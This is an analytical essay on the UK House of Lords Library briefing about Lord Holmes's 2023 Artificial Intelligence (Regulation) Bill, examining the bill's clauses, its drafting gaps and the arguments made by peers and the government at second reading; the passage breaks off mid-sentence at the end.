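# The House of Lords Library briefing on Lord Holmes's Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill

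## What is the briefing, and how did it present the bill?

Lord Holmes of Richmond introduced the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament, on 22 November 2023. The House of Lords Library published a briefing on 18 March 2024 to prepare members of the House, called peers, for the bill's second reading four days later. A second reading is the first full debate on a bill and deals with its general purpose, leaving the detailed wording for later.

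The Library is the research service of the House of Lords. Its staff write impartial briefings for members and publish them. Briefings on bills are routine. UK Parliament's *Lords private members' bills in the 2023-24 session* (2024) covers 16 bills, on subjects including AI, pet abduction and the lease of London Zoo, and links to a Library briefing for each.

Many of the peers who speak at a second reading are not specialists, and they have only a few minutes each. Parallel Parliament's *All 4 Parliamentary debates in the Lords on 22nd Mar 2024* (2024) reproduces the official record of the AI debate. Lord Young of Cookham said he knew very little about the subject and had picked up what he could from sitting beside Lord Holmes. Baroness Twycross, speaking for Labour, was standing in for an absent colleague and used much of the material he had prepared. Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd gave himself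 five minutes for eight points. Peers could also turn to people with a stake in the outcome. Lord Holmes thanked the organisations that had sent briefings to him and other members, and Baroness Finlay of Llandaff thanked him for a meeting at which he had explained the bill in detail. The Library's authors take no side, so supporters and opponents of a bill can both start from their account.

In another debate on the same day, for example, Lord Moylan proposed a committee on the sentience of the human foetus. He cited a "very helpful note from the Library" for the current scientific conclusion that a foetus is unlikely to perceive pain before 28 weeks. He treated the Library's account as the agreed starting point, even though that conclusion did little for his case and he went on to describe opinion against it.

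### How a private member's bill reaches a debate

Lord Holmes's bill was a private member's bill, which a member of either House proposes without acting for the government. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL] 2023-24*, a peer may introduce such a bill at any time during a parliamentary session, which lasts roughly a year. Introducing one is therefore easy, but debating time is scarce. The Lords usually debates these bills on Fridays, and a ballot at the start of the session decides whose bills come first. Chris Holmes' *Private Members’ Bill to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, a post on his website, says his bill came out near the top. It still waited four months for its second reading, and it shared that Friday with Lord Moylan's bill and another on genocide.

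Few private members' bills become law. A bill has to pass both Houses before the session ends, and the government controls most of the time in the House of Commons. In 2023–24, five of the 16 bills on UK Parliament's page became Acts. All five finished their Lords stages on 24 May 2024 and became law the same day, which was possible only because the Commons had already passed them. Four others, including the AI bill, had gone from the Lords to the Commons, and none became law before the session closed.

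Peers in the AI debate knew that the bill was unlikely to become law without government support. Lord Empey, an Ulster Unionist, hoped that the government would take it over, "because that is the only way that it will become law", and Viscount Chandos, a Labour peer, urged ministers to give it parliamentary time. Even so, *The future of UK AI regulation* (2024), an article by the law firm Kennedys, points out that members also often use private members' bills to start debates on important issues and to test opinion in Parliament on where new law might be necessary.

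Lord Holmes is a Conservative life peer, and Bracy (2024) described him in *Proposed UK AI regulation bill receives second reading in House of Lords* as a member of the Lords Science and Technology Committee. The Conservatives were in government at the time, so he was asking ministers of his own party to change their policy. His nine-clause bill would have created an AI Authority, a new public body to coordinate existing regulators on AI, and written principles for regulating AI into law. It also had clauses on product testing, on labelling and the use of other people's data, on public engagement, and on a responsible AI officer in each business that develops, deploys or uses AI.

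### A "departure" from government policy

Parliament's list of papers for the bill, UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2023), includes the bill's text, a December 2023 report from the Lords committee that examines delegated powers (powers for ministers to make detailed law later), and the Library's briefing. In the debate, Lord Clement-Jones, who spoke for the Liberal Democrats, said the Library had written early in the briefing that the bill "would represent a departure from the UK government's current approach" to regulating AI.

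That approach dated from a white paper, a government policy document, of March 2023. Ministers left AI to existing regulators, such as those for communications, finance and data protection, each in its own field. They asked these regulators to apply five principles covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the ability to contest a decision. They declined at first to put the principles into law, and they declined to create a new regulator. The Library's sentence is correct because the bill would have done both.

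It is harder to judge how large the departure was. Lord Holmes told the House that he had taken many of his principles from the white paper, and that the AI Authority would in many ways not be much bigger in scope than the unit the government was already planning inside its technology department. The wording supports this. In the white paper, which the House of Lords Library (2023) had summarised at length in an article the previous summer, the government promised central horizon-scanning "to inform a coherent response to emerging AI technology trends". Bracy quotes Lord Holmes's proposals, which gave the AI Authority the same task in the same words. He mainly changed the legal force behind the ideas.

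Lawyers who summarised the bill differed on how closely it matched the government's approach, probably for this reason. An article on JD Supra, a site that carries law firms' commentary, said the bill "largely reflects the approach of the UK Government". Wiggin's *Private members’ bill to regulate AI receives second reading* contrasts it with the government's framework and points to the decision not to give the principles a statutory footing. Whittaker, in *AI Regulations for the UK?*, noted both similarities and differences. All of these descriptions are defensible, but the Library's emphasis seems right for a debate on whether to pass a bill, because a bill exists to change the law, and Lord Holmes and the government disagreed about what the law should require.

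The government and Lord Holmes disagreed partly about timing. Ministers had written in the white paper that, after an initial period, they expected to introduce a duty on regulators to have due regard to the principles, unless the framework worked without legislation. So the government had postponed a limited law and kept the option of never passing it, while Lord Holmes wanted a broader one immediately.

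A private member's bill needs the government's help, or at least its tolerance. Ministers had confirmed their policy only the month before the debate, so a bill that conflicted with it was unlikely to get either. A peer who read the Library's comparison of the bill with existing policy could reasonably expect the minister to resist the bill, and could prepare for that argument.

Comparing the bill with the government's policy doesn't show whether that policy was good. It also treats the policy as the default, so anyone who wants to change it has to justify doing so. With nine clauses, the bill looks modest next to the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk and places strict obligations on the high-risk ones. The government had also conceded that some AI risks fall into gaps between regulators, and as a response to that problem the bill looks more like a repair than a departure.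 Kennedys cites press reports from 15 April 2024, less than a month after the debate, that officials were considering regulation for the most powerful models. The Library had allowed for such a change by calling the government's approach "current", but a hurried reader could still think the policy was more settled than it was.

Lord Clement-Jones agreed with the Library that the bill was a departure, and he welcomed it. He said that the Library "warns us" of this, but "warns" was his word, and the Library's sentence did not judge whether the departure was good or bad. Given the "timidity" of the white paper and of the government's later response to its consultation, he said, a departure was very much a "#StepInTheRightDirection". He used the hashtag to tease Lord Holmes, who had opened the debate by suggesting some for social media.

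This answer works only if the policy was timid, and he spent a good part of his speech arguing that it was. He argued that regulators had received principles to apply but no new powers. There was no lead regulator, and the government seemed to expect regulators to somehow "join the dots" between their sectors. He also wanted more than the bill offered. He preferred a system, taken from a Commons committee's interim report, that would combine risk-based rules across all sectors with specific rules in sectors such as financial services. By that standard, the bill was "a really good start" and the government's policy fell even further short.

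Baroness Twycross picked up the sentence from him, compared it with the government's argument that legislation would be premature, and replied that this "cannot be the case". Both peers who used the Library's words sat in opposition and used them against ministers. A minister could have quoted the same words as a reason for caution, which is some evidence that the Library had put the point neutrally, even though it could have chosen a different baseline.

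### The Library's article of July 2023

The House of Lords Library wrote its earlier article, on the development, risks and regulation of AI, for a debate scheduled for 24 July 2023. Lord Ravensdale, a crossbencher (a peer who belongs to no party group), had put down a motion that the House "takes note" of advanced AI, its risks and the possible ways to regulate it. Such a motion lets peers discuss a subject without deciding anything. There was no bill to compare with government policy, and the article covered the subject broadly, in five parts: what AI is, its likely benefits and risks, calls for faster regulation, the UK's approach, and the approaches of the European Union and the United States.

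Much of the briefing is background for newcomers. It defines the main kinds of AI and includes ChatGPT's own definitions for comparison. It reports that the UK industry had 3,170 companies and £10.6bn in revenue from AI, and it collects estimates of the effect on jobs. A case study covers the use of copyrighted work to train AI models. The sources range from government papers and parliamentary committees to consultancies, campaigners and OpenAI.

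On disputed questions, the Library said who held each view and often included an opposing one. It described the March 2023 open letter in which more than 1,000 signatories called for a pause of at least six months in building "giant" AI systems, then gave the objection from BCS, the chartered institute for IT, that bad actors would ignore a pause and gain an advantage. After describing the EU's draft AI Act, it gave the British government's reasons for rejecting that model. It later reported the view of Sir Tony Blair and Lord Hague, former leaders of the Labour and Conservative parties, that the European and American approaches both had problems.

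The July 2023 article presents UK policy as one approach among several, whereas the sentence that Lord Clement-Jones quoted makes it the standard of comparison. A peer who had read the earlier article would have recognised some of Lord Holmes's proposals. The article set out the government's five principles and its list of central functions, including support for sandboxes, in which firms test new products under supervision. It reported that Sir Tony Blair and Lord Hague wanted the UK to establish an AI regulator in the medium term. It also listed the recommendations of BCS, including "clear and unambiguous health warnings" on AI products and services. Eight months later, Lord Ranger of Northwood asked Lord Holmes to remove "unambiguous health warnings" from the bill's clause on labelling.

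## What would the bill have made law?

Very little of the bill would have bound anyone on the day it became an Act. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, the text that Lord Holmes introduced, is five pages long. Its most important clauses would have required the Secretary of State, a senior government minister, to write the rules later in regulations, which Parliament examines much less closely than bills.

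The bill's text did not change in the Lords. Peers tabled no amendments, so on 24 April 2024 the House dropped the committee stage, in which members go through a bill in detail, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2024). UK Parliament's list of papers for the bill includes no explanatory notes, so a reader who wanted to know what a clause meant had only its wording, the Library's briefing, Lord Holmes's speeches and commentary from a few law firms.

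### The AI Authority

Clause 1 would require the Secretary of State to make regulations creating the AI Authority, with no deadline for doing so. The clause lists eleven functions, several of them about coordination. The Authority would ensure that "relevant regulators" take account of AI and align their approaches, and it would promote compatibility with other countries' rules. It would look for gaps in regulators' responsibilities and in existing laws on matters such as product safety, privacy and consumer protection. It would also assess risks across the economy, watch for new trends, and evaluate whether the whole system was working and supporting innovation. The remaining functions are to support test schemes that help innovators get products to market, accredit independent AI auditors, and educate businesses and the public.

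Lord Young of Cookham thought the gap analysis was worth keeping even if the rest of the bill fell. In the debate record on Parallel Parliament, he said he had searched the government's policy documents for a list of all the regulators and what they regulate, but had not found one. In education, he could name a government department and the bodies that inspect schools, oversee exams and deal with universities, but he could not tell which of the four was looking at AI that marks homework.

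The bill would have required the Authority to "ensure" that regulators take account of AI, but it gave the Authority no power to direct regulators or demand information from them, and it gave regulators no duty to cooperate. Ministers might have tried to add such powers in the regulations that set up the Authority, although clause 1 mentions only creating it. On the text alone, the Authority could have reviewed and advised, but would have needed regulators' goodwill to do anything more.

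The bill also leaves "relevant regulators" undefined. Lord Davies of Brixton asked about this at second reading. In his closing speech, which he published on his website as *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, Lord Holmes (2024) admitted that he was probably allowing the word "relevant" to do "some quite heavy lifting". He meant all the economic regulators and any others in sectors where AI is being developed, deployed and used, which would cover most regulators.

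The Secretary of State could rewrite the eleven functions or dissolve the Authority after consulting whomever he or she considered appropriate. Dissolving it would require the agreement of both Houses, but not a new Act.

### The principles

Clause 2 contains 14 principles. The first five repeat those of the government's white paper. Three more apply to businesses that develop, deploy or use AI. These businesses should be transparent about it, test it thoroughly and obey the law, including data protection and intellectual property law. Five apply to AI itself, which should comply with equalities legislation, be inclusive by design, avoid unlawful discrimination, meet the needs of poorer, older and disabled people, and generate data that others can find and reuse. The last principle is that any burden should be proportionate to the benefits, taking into account the risk to consumers and the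 effect on the UK's international competitiveness.

The only legal duty in clause 2 falls on the AI Authority, which must "have regard to" the principles. This means it has to consider them when it acts, but it may still give more weight to something else. The clause does not bind businesses directly, so a firm that tested its AI carelessly would not break it. Some early summaries missed this. *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill has first reading in the House of Lords* (2023), a note from the Society for Computers and Law, said that any organisation using AI "is required" to be transparent and to test its AI.

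The bill would not have required existing regulators to follow the principles either. Its duty applied only to the new Authority, which would have had no customers, licences or inspections of its own. On this point, the bill would have done less than the duty on regulators that ministers had postponed.

The bill would have let the Secretary of State amend the principles after consultation. Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher who supported the bill, wanted to add more, including children's rights and employment rights in workplaces where AI manages staff.

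### Sandboxes and public engagement

The Authority would have to work with relevant regulators to set up regulatory sandboxes. Clause 3 defines a sandbox as an arrangement that lets businesses test new ideas on real consumers, on a small scale and with a clear objective, while regulators help them choose suitable consumer protections.

Lord Holmes took the sandbox model from finance, where the UK began one in 2016. The conditions in clause 3 are close to those for the sandbox run by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms. According to Financial Planning Today's *600 firms use FCA's regulatory sandbox*, the FCA scheme is open to authorised firms, unauthorised firms that need authorisation, and technology businesses that want to launch products for UK financial firms. The bill would admit the same three groups, but widens the third to technology firms that serve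 UK firms "doing regulated activities".

This vocabulary fits other sectors badly. A bank needs authorisation to trade, but a company that makes homework-marking software may not need anyone's permission. If it doesn't, it is hard to see which group it belongs to. The Secretary of State could have fixed this by amending the definition.

Clause 6 requires the Authority to run a programme of "meaningful, long-term public engagement" on the opportunities and risks of AI, and to consult the public on how best to do it. The clause sets no minimum for the programme's content. In his opening speech, Lord Holmes called this probably the most important clause in the bill, because he did not think people would trust AI without it. Clauses 3 and 6 need no further regulations, but neither could have any effect until the minister had created the Authority.

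### AI responsible officers

Clause 4 would apply to far more organisations. It would require the Secretary of State to make regulations under which any business that develops, deploys or uses AI must have an AI responsible officer. The officer would have to ensure that the business uses AI in a safe, ethical, unbiased and non-discriminatory way and, "so far as reasonably practicable", that the data it uses in AI is unbiased. The first duty has no such qualification, so read literally it would require the officer to guarantee a result.

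The bill does not exempt small firms from the officer requirement. Lord Holmes told the House that the officer was a role that need not be one person's whole job in a start-up, and that the requirement must be subject to the proportionality principle. The bill supports that assurance only indirectly, because the principle guides the Authority, while the Secretary of State writes the regulations. The minister would have to consult the Authority first, and the Authority would presumably raise proportionality, but the minister could ignore its advice.

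The same clause contains the one change that would have affected companies immediately. It would have amended the *Companies Act 2006* so that a company's strategic report had to cover any development, deployment or use of AI by the company, and give the name and activities of its AI responsible officer. Directors use this report to explain the company's performance and risks to shareholders each year.

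Two limits in the existing Act narrow this requirement. First, the subsection applies only to quoted companies. The Financial Reporting Council's *Guidance on the Strategic Report Appendix II and Appendix III* defines these as companies whose shares are on the UK's official list, are officially listed in a European Economic Area state, or trade on the New York Stock Exchange or Nasdaq. Second, a quoted company has to include the information only "to the extent necessary" for an understanding of its business. A company that leaves out environmental, employee or social matters must say so, but Lord Holmes's amendment did not extend that rule to AI, so a company that thought its use of AI unimportant could have left it out without saying so.

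### Training data, labelling and audit

Clause 5 would also require the Secretary of State to make regulations. Under these regulations, anyone involved in training AI would have to give the Authority a record of all the third-party data and intellectual property used in the training, and assure it that they used that material with informed consent and complied with copyright. Suppliers of products or services involving AI would have to give customers "clear and unambiguous health warnings", labels, and a chance to give or refuse consent in advance. Businesses that develop, deploy or use AI would have to let auditors accredited by the Authority examine their processes and systems.

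The minister could have chosen express consent, where the developer must ask first, or implied consent, where the developer may go ahead unless the owner opts out, and could have chosen differently for different cases. This choice would have mattered greatly to writers, artists and musicians. Lord Holmes said that the creative industries wanted use of their work to be "consented, negotiated, paid-for", and that his bill would change the present situation. But clause 5 would have allowed an opt-out system, and it contained no duty to pay. Lord Freyberg pointed out that artists would have welcomed a specific clause on remuneration.

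The clause also has a drafting fault. Paragraph (a) opens with "any person involved in training AI must", and all four duties are numbered items under those words. The first two follow grammatically. The other two, on labelling and audits, have their own subjects, "any person supplying a product or service" and "any business which develops, deploys or uses AI", so they do not fit after "must". There is no paragraph (b), which suggests that these two duties should have been separate paragraphs.

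Lawyers interpreted this differently. SCL and Haynes Boone's *Private Members' Bill on Artificial Intelligence Introduced in House of Lords* (2023), a law firm's commentary, presented the labelling and audit duties as free-standing. Data Protection Report, a blog by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, laid both duties out among the things that a trainer of AI must assure the Authority about. On that reading, a developer would have to vouch for the conduct of other businesses. Lord Holmes much more likely meant the duties to be free-standing, since he told the House that anyone subject to a service with AI in it would see a clear label. A minister could have settled the question in the regulations, but an unclear power invites a legal challenge from a business that objects to an audit.

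The Norton Rose Fulbright lawyers also thought some requirements, such as letting users consent to the use of AI, did not make commercial sense, and expected them to be removed or refined in debate.

### What counts as AI

Clause 7 sets the scope of all these duties by defining AI. The definition covers technology that makes it possible to program or train a device or software to perceive environments through data, interpret data using automated processing "designed to approximate cognitive abilities", and make recommendations, predictions or decisions, with the aim of achieving a specific objective. It includes generative AI, meaning "deep or large language models" that can generate text and other content.

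Chris Holmes, on his website, described the definition as broadly aligned with that of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. But its main part matches word for word a definition already used in UK law by *The National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2021), regulations that identify sensitive types of company whose sale the government wants to know about. Unlike the bill, those regulations also define "cognitive abilities", with a list that includes reasoning, learning and planning, and cover AI companies only if their work serves one of three purposes: identifying or tracking people, objects or events; advanced robotics; or cyber security.

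Lord Holmes said that he had deliberately made the definition broad and expected the House to debate it. The Norton Rose Fulbright lawyers thought it might even cover sophisticated office automation that makes no decisions of its own. A broad definition does little harm where it only sets the remit of a coordinating body, but it matters more in clause 4, because "any business which uses AI" could soon mean nearly every business in the country.

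### Votes, offences and the committee's report

Under clause 8, some of the regulations could become law only after both Houses had approved a draft. The others would become law without a vote, although either House could annul them.

| Regulations | Clause | Vote of both Houses needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Creating the AI Authority, changing its functions or dissolving it | 1 | Yes |
| Changing the principles | 2 | Yes |
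| Changing the definition of a sandbox | 3 | No |
| Requiring AI responsible officers, or changing their duties and the new Companies Act wording | 4 | No |
| Training records, consent, labelling and audit | 5 | No |
| Any regulations that create offences or impose fees, penalties or fines | 8 | Yes |

Lord Holmes said that the power to create offences and fines would "give teeth" to the bill. The clause sets no maximum fine or sentence and does not specify which breaches would be offences. He also said that regulations applying to Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland would have to go through the legislatures there, but the bill only requires a minister to lay them before those legislatures, which have no vote.

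The House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee called the bill "a framework bill that leaves much of the detail" to regulations in its *4th Report of Session 2023–24*, published on 14 December 2023. It noted that the bill did not define "relevant regulators". It also observed that each of the first three clauses, which covered functions, principles and sandboxes, set out detailed provisions and then allowed ministers to rewrite them. The committee drew the House's attention to these "wide powers to rewrite significant parts of the Bill".

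This was fairly mild criticism. The committee recommended no change to the AI bill, though in the same report it recommended one to a private member's bill on asylum. It said it held private members' bills to the same standards as government bills, while recognising that their sponsors have no officials or professional parliamentary drafters to help them.

The House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee made no comment on clauses 4, 5 and 8, though its past reports suggest it could have found more to criticise. Its report *Democracy Denied?* (2021) repeated its view that regulations which alter an Act of Parliament should normally need a vote of both Houses. Clause 4 would let a minister alter the bill's new wording in the Companies Act without one. The Lords Constitution Committee's *The Legislative Process* (2018) went further, calling it "constitutionally unacceptable"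 for governments to create criminal offences and public bodies through delegated powers, both of which the bill provides for. *Legislative standards of the Constitution Committee* (2025) repeats the objection to creating offences this way.

Lord Holmes had some defence for leaving rules to ministers, since the bill itself named the new body, listed its functions and required a parliamentary vote before ministers could create any offence. He also argued that regulation has to change as the technology does, which is easier if ministers can update the rules without a new Act. But this flexibility made the bill harder to judge, because the rules that would matter most to businesses did not yet exist.

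### A retailer and the developer of its hiring software

One of Lord Holmes's examples was a person disadvantaged by an AI decision about a recruitment shortlist. Suppose a retailer on the UK's official list buys software that screens CVs. A small private company developed the software and trained it on old CVs and the hiring decisions that followed.

The Act would come into force on the day it was passed, but the developer would have no new duties that day. It would not have to hand over its training records, because there would be no Authority to receive them. The retailer is a quoted company, so the change to the Companies Act would apply to its next strategic report. Shareholders can probably understand a chain of shops without knowing how it sorts CVs, though, so the retailer could leave the software out of the report. It would have no AI responsible officer to name. Both companies would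 still have to obey existing discrimination and data protection law.

The next steps would depend on ministers. They would first need a vote of both Houses to create the Authority, because the Secretary of State would have to consult it before making regulations on officers, training data, labelling or audit.

Once those regulations existed, the developer would have the most to do. It would have to record every third-party CV in its training data and assure the Authority that it had informed consent to use each one. If the minister had chosen to require express consent, the developer might have to find thousands of past applicants and ask them, or retrain the software on other data. It would also have to appoint an AI responsible officer, give its customers warnings and labels, and allow audits by accredited auditors.

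The retailer would also need an officer and have to admit auditors. Its officer would have to ensure that the screening was unbiased without having seen how the software was trained, so the retailer would probably use its contract to require that information from the developer. The retailer would not have to supply training records unless it trained the software further on its own past hiring decisions, which would make it "involved in training AI" as well. Either company could be fined or prosecuted for a breach only if the regulations allowed it and both Houses had approved them.

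The job applicant would gain less than Lord Holmes's speech suggested. Clause 5 would give "customers" warnings and a choice, but the developer's customer is the retailer, and a job applicant is not ordinarily a customer of either company. Unless ministers interpreted "customers" broadly, the applicant would have no right under clause 5 to a warning or to refuse the screening. Clause 2 includes contestability and redress among its principles, but the bill gives applicants no way to complain. Lord Holmes had asked where such an applicant could go, and under his bill the Authority would have had to look for an answer in its gap analysis.

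## What did the government, peers and outside bodies say about it?

Six weeks before the debate, the UK government published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), its response to a consultation on the white paper. It includes a fictional case in which an accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool from a British company, which built it on a foreign company's AI model. The model was trained on biased employment records, and the tool rejects a well-qualified applicant, Ms Smith. Ministers explained that under equality law it can be difficult to hold anyone except the accountancy firm liable, even if the other companies were better placed to prevent the harm.

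The government promised to analyse the problem further but did not promise legislation. This was typical of its position in March 2024, when it accepted that the law had gaps but argued that it was too early to fill them.

### The government's reasons for waiting

Ministers had set out the policy a year earlier in the UK government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). Their main reason for leaving existing regulators to apply its five principles was that the risk of AI depends on what people use it for. A chatbot is much less dangerous when it summarises a long article than when it gives medical advice, so ministers preferred to leave each use to a regulator that already understood the field.

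Ministers also feared that "rigid and onerous" legal requirements would hold back innovation and make it harder to respond as the technology changed. But businesses had told them that a lack of rules across sectors created uncertainty, which could also stifle innovation. Ministers hoped that shared principles, with a central team to coordinate regulators, would provide enough consistency without a new law.

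The February 2024 response kept this plan and added money and deadlines. Regulators would get £10 million to build their AI expertise, and ministers asked several of them to publish their plans by 30 April. A new team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology would monitor risks across the economy, and ministers promised a steering committee of government representatives and regulators by spring. In *High hopes but little movement*, Sanchez-Graells found "very little movement" from the white paper and a regulatory architecture still "under construction".

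That seems fair for most uses of AI, but ministers had changed their position on the most powerful general-purpose models. They admitted that these systems don't fit neatly within any one regulator's remit, and they made a case for binding rules on the few companies that develop them. Before legislating, they wanted to be satisfied that voluntary measures and existing powers were not enough, and that a law would significantly reduce the risk without unduly dampening innovation and competition. They set no date for deciding this, and no measure others could use to judge when legislation was needed.

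### What outside bodies wanted

Peers quoted several organisations in support of regulation, though most of the remarks concerned AI policy in general and not Lord Holmes's bill.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI on society, called the government's approach "all eyes, no hands", a phrase that three speakers in the debate repeated. *UK AI regulation*, an article by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, quotes the Institute's statement at length. The Institute gave the government some credit for strengthening its light-touch approach, but complained that ministers had equipped themselves to watch for risks without the powers and resources to prevent them. The article presents the AI Authority as an attempt to fill this gap, though the bill gave the Authority so little power that it would have filled only part of it.

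The copyright society DACS surveyed 1,000 artists and their representatives. According to Lord Freyberg, a crossbencher and DACS member, 74% were concerned about their work being used to train AI, and 89% wanted more regulation of AI. He took the second figure as support for the bill's measures, though it shows only that respondents wanted more regulation of some kind. He also thought artists would have welcomed a duty to pay them, which the bill lacked.

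Lord Holmes also quoted Dan Guthrie, director-general of the Alliance for Intellectual Property, who found it extraordinary that very large businesses take creators' work without consent or payment while fiercely defending their own. This was again an argument for a principle that the bill only partly served.

Baroness Kidron argued for AI responsible officers by citing the chief executive of the International Association of Privacy Professionals, who had told her that the world would need hundreds of thousands of AI professionals working to common standards. He was not a neutral source, because his members would be obvious candidates for such jobs.

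Law firms were more guarded. *UK House of Lords introduce bill setting the stage for AI regulation* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2023) described the officer requirement as "a significant change for UK businesses". In *Could an Artificial Intelligence Bill become reality* (2023), Lewis Silkin cited the EU's experience as evidence that turning high-level principles into enforceable requirements can be tricky, and considered the bill unlikely to become law in its original form. Kennedys wanted clear, consistent and coordinated policy, which either a statute or a well-run central team could in principle provide.

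Ministers listed the large AI developers Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among supporters of the government's general approach, and Computer Weekly reported that the tech industry welcomed it for balancing safety and innovation. These companies had an interest in avoiding new legal duties, just as artists had an interest in payment.

### Regulation and innovation

Twenty people spoke at second reading on 22 March 2024. Only Baroness Stowell of Beeston, the Conservative chair of the Communications and Digital Committee, said outright that she could not support the bill. Viscount Camrose, the junior technology minister who replied for the government, expressed "reservations". The debate is weak evidence of opinion in the whole House, because peers choose which debates to speak in and a Friday debate on a private member's bill tends to attract its supporters.

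In Hansard's *Second Reading* (2024), the official record of the debate, Lord Holmes opened by arguing that "right-sized regulation" is good for innovation and inward investment, and that a country need not choose between heavy regulation and none. His best evidence was the UK's financial sandbox, which he said well over 50 jurisdictions had copied. Viscount Chandos cited a representative of the drug company Merck, who had told a Lords committee that the life sciences industry thrives in countries with strong regulation.

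Both examples are relevant, but they come from industries where customers and investors already expected close supervision. Lord Holmes also cited PwC's forecast that AI would add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030. Baroness Moyo, a Conservative, used the same forecast to warn against too much caution. Both could use it because the forecast estimates the value of AI without comparing countries that regulate AI with countries that don't.

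Baroness Moyo supported the bill but thought it emphasised risk over innovation and investment. She feared the AI Authority would come to treat innovation as "a distant or secondary objective". The bill's sandboxes and proportionality principle partly addressed this, but neither could guarantee how the Authority's staff would behave. Lord Holmes did not respond to her concern about the Authority's culture in his closing speech.

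Baroness Stowell worried that extensive rules could entrench the market power of the largest technology firms, and that those firms might also capture the regulator, so that it served their interests. She was arguing mainly against copying the EU, but her objection has some force against a bill that required any business that develops, deploys or uses AI, however small, to have an AI responsible officer. Lord Holmes had already tried to answer this objection by saying that a start-up need not assign a whole person to the role.

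Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a crossbencher and former head of the judiciary in England and Wales, agreed that innovators were horrified by the prospect of regulation, and blamed the complexity of the regulation they were used to. The bill appealed to him because it was simple. But it was simple partly because it left the detail to ministers, who could have made the regulations as complicated as they wanted.

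Viscount Camrose, for the government, said that laws passed too soon could be ineffective, disproportionate or quickly out of date. Lord Holmes conceded that heavy-handed regulation would stifle innovation, but replied that a law based on principles could adapt as the technology changed. His reply addresses the risk of a law going out of date better than the risk of it being ineffective or disproportionate.

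### A new body or the existing ones

Baroness Stowell opposed the bill because she did "not agree with the concept of an AI authority". She wanted existing regulators to have the means to hold technology firms to account in their own sectors. Lord Vaizey of Didcot, another Conservative, thought there were already too many bodies with unclear boundaries and preferred to rely on the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which regulators such as Ofcom and the FCA work together. Lord Ranger of Northwood, also a Conservative, did not believe that any single authority could manage AI, and said this one would need "vast cross-cutting capability and resources".

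Lord Young of Cookham's doubts were milder. He called the bill a "heroic first shot" at legislation. Simplifying, he said that Lord Holmes was working from the top down and the government from the bottom up, and that the two approaches would eventually have to converge. He worried that companies could exploit the differences between incompatible national rules, and hoped for modest international agreement first. His sharpest criticism was of the government's policy, over the missing list of regulators.

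Lord Holmes had said at the start that he was not proposing a "do-it-all, huge, cumbersome regulator". This answers the charge of duplication well, because his Authority would have coordinated existing regulators without taking over their work. It answers Lord Ranger's objection to the range of the Authority's tasks less well, because a small body with eleven functions might do many of them badly. Nobody in the debate estimated what the Authority would cost. The Bishop of Worcester suggested that industry should pay, as it was beginning to under the *Online Safety Act*, and the bill would have allowed ministers to impose fees.

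The bill's supporters wanted different things from the new Authority. Lord Fairfax of Cameron called for a "dedicated, unitary, high-expertise and very well-funded" regulator, much more than the bill provided. Lord Thomas wanted to revive self-regulation under an independent regulator, and Baroness Finlay of Llandaff wanted a light touch across many fields. They could all support the bill partly because it contained so little detail about the Authority's powers.

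Lord Empey thought that adding AI to existing regulators' already long agendas would produce a "dilute and feeble" result. The government was already doing much of the central work, so Viscount Camrose could not reply that it was unnecessary. Ministers had promised central tasks in the white paper, such as assessing risks across the economy and looking for gaps, and the bill lists them all among the Authority's functions.

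The minister said a team inside his department, with no statutory basis, was the most proportionate arrangement "at present", though there might be a case for moving it later. Lord Thomas had already objected that a small body within a ministry would lack openness, and that a regulator must be independent. The minister didn't explain how a team of civil servants could be independent of the government that employed them. Independence mattered because the team was also supposed to evaluate how well the government's own framework was working.

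### Principles without legal force

Lord Holmes argued that if the principles were good enough for the white paper, the government should commit to them in law. The Bishop of Worcester went further, saying the principles needed legal powers and financial penalties because big technology companies had repeatedly put profit before users' safety. The government had itself written in its February response that commercial incentives may not always match the public good, and that voluntary measures would be harder to manage as more firms built powerful systems. Lord Young read part of this passage to the House.

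Viscount Camrose replied that regulators could act immediately within their existing remits. For example, the competition regulator had reviewed the market for foundation models, the large models that companies use to build other AI products, and the data protection regulator had updated its guidance on fairness. But both had a law to work from, and asking a regulator to apply a principle does not give it power over a company if it has none already. The minister partly accepted this, since he still anticipated a statutory duty on regulators and promised a review of their powers.

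Lord Vaizey made a better case for voluntary rules. He thought AI could proceed largely through self-regulation, because the internet had long run on technical standards that its users and builders developed. The comparison works less well for the harms Lord Holmes described. Companies follow internet standards because their products won't connect otherwise, but an employer gains little from telling applicants that software rejected them.

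The minister said that a legal requirement to have AI responsible officers would be premature even for developers of the most capable systems, and could quickly become burdensome for everyone else. This was one of his stronger points, because clause 4 would have covered so many businesses. Baroness Kidron had praised the idea but did not discuss the cost to small firms.

His objection to labelling was less convincing. He said that the technology for labelling and identifying AI was at an early stage and had not been proved feasible on a large scale. That is a good reason not to require a reliable mark on every AI-generated image, as Lord Freyberg had asked. But the bill would have required suppliers to tell customers that a product or service involved AI, and a bank that uses AI to assess loans needs no new technology to tell applicants that it does.

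### The question of timing

Lord Holmes asked what anyone would learn about matters such as citizens' rights, consumer protection and intellectual property by waiting another year. Viscount Camrose answered that every country would need legislation once it better understood the risks from "the most capable AI systems".

The two men were talking about different risks. Waiting made some sense for the newest models, whose developers do not always know what a model can do until they test it. Lord Holmes's examples were a recruitment shortlist, a refused loan and a decision about a liver transplant. The government had already described how a biased recruitment tool could leave the wrong company liable, and another year of research on advanced models would not have changed that. The government's best argument for waiting on these ordinary uses was that regulators' plans, due within six weeks, might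 show which powers were missing.

Viscount Camrose did not answer several more specific requests:

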